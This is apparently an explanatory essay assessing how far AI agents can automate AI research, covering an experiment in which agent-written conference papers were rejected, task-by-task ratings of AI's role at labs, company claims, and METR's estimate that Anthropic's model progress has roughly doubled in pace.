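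The main reply to the sceptics is that AI research suits agents unusually well, because researchers work in code and text and many of their results are numbers. An agent trying to speed up a training program can time it after each change, but it can't measure the appeal of a floor plan in the same way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents beat human experts at such work, including optimising small language models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

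But in all these tests, somebody had already chosen the goal. A researcher also has to pick a question, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed. These tasks are closer to the work that agents failed to do at Epoch AI, where GPT-6 Astra mistook its own botched runs for a discovery. If research depends heavily on such tasks, we can infer little about how well agents would do it from either good results on checkable tasks or bad results on floor plans.

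### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested this directly. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent wrote a paper on one question. One or more of the original authors, who knew the question well after months of work on it, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

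One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for graphics processors.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but didn't help with the research. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

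The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

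An AI reviewer in the setup kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, as did most of the launch agents on the Remote Labor Index.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But neither score was borderline, and a second run of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold had most of the same problems. (That agent managed its budget badly in the opposite way, by spending all $3,000 in just over two days.)

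A fairer objection is that the standard was very high. Many working researchers would struggle to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, and nobody measured how a person would do under the same limits. The experiment therefore shows only that Opus 4.8 couldn't replace a strong researcher on a whole project, not that it couldn't help one.

The result may also be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. But in METR's November tests, staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests that newer models still have trouble designing research.

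### Which parts of research agents do

"AI research" covers many tasks, and agents are much better at some than others. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task on its own). Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It made the list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and a list makes it easier to see which tasks a benchmark leaves out.

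OpenAI has since used the same phases to sort its own agents' work, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Together with the two rejected papers, this gives a rough picture of where agents stand:

| Phase | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | High-level planning is a minimal part of their output at OpenAI; on the two papers, they stuck with failing approaches |
| Design ideas and experiments | Reasonable first hypotheses, but experiments too small to test them |
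| Build code and datasets | Code was their main output at OpenAI in January 2026 and has grown since; on the two papers, the code worked but the data was poorly chosen |
| Run training and tests | Monitoring of runs has grown notably at OpenAI; on the two papers, they managed hundreds of hours of computing |
| Analyse results | Sweeping conclusions from a few tests |
| Communicate findings | Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit |

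The planning figure could understate how much agents influence decisions, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, even when the project's code takes thousands of lines. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. But choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project, and Anthropic thought people were better at judging which problems matter and when to give up on an approach.

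### What the companies claim

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

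These statements are consistent, since the definition includes human direction, but they show that the claim is far from a claim of autonomous research. The Remote Labor Index doesn't allow human intervention, so many of OpenAI's successes might have been failures under its rules. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI counted only those whose outcome its automated classifier could determine.

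Later that month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

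Claude models made these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. One Claude model investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another assigned the level. Such records probably contain more about what Claude did than about what researchers decided in conversation. The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4.

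Neither company's figures measure how fast research progresses. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

### Twice the pace, with AI as an assistant

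The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November. After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

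METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Yet Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own.

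This is a serious problem for the sceptical argument, because AI can apparently speed up research a great deal without doing whole projects. A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI helps with, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it only doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would go 1.8 times as fast. Modest help with nearly everything can therefore matter more than full automation of a quarter. (These shares come from Anthropic's index and may not match researchers' time, so the example shows only that the two findings are compatible.)

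The same formula gives the sceptics a better argument. If AI speeds up everything except a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. If it can't speed up half the work, research can go at most twice as fast. Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, has applied similar reasoning to faster coding, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The limit could come from judging which questions are worth asking, which is also where agents look weakest.

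Some human bottlenecks have already appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This waiting is a smaller problem than the figure suggests, because one researcher can run many agents and an idle agent costs little. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

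### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said it was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. METR did publish an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes every developer's models.

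The estimate of 1.9 times also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 times excluded the newest internal models, so the increase to 1.9 isn't evidence that research sped up further between the two estimates.

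Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast. METR gave the polls very little weight.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not work on the report. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling doesn't show that the next model will speed up research by even more, and the public evidence covers about one year at one company. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains that the report "is missing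 too much", and Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence.

### Breadth and speed

Scores on freelance and office work are a poor measure of how fast AI research moves, but much better evidence of how many kinds of work AI can take over, which METR's estimate doesn't cover. A company could make two years' worth of progress in one year on coding and mathematics while its models improved at their old pace on design, negotiation or running a shop. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the Elasticity Institute that separates such "narrow" gains from "broad" ones because the two have different economic consequences.

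The Remote Labor Index is a useful outside check on the companies' claims about faster AI research because its standard is fixed and Anthropic can't redact the scores. If research has doubled its pace and the benefits are broad, scores on the index should keep rising quickly for several companies' models, not just for Fable 5.2. If index scores stall while coding scores climb, that would suggest the acceleration is narrow.

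The index would be a poor early warning of automated research, because an AI company could hand most of its coding, experiments and monitoring to agents that still can't produce an acceptable cartoon. A high score wouldn't show that agents can automate research either, because agents doing freelance projects are given a brief that specifies what to make, and researchers have to work that out themselves.
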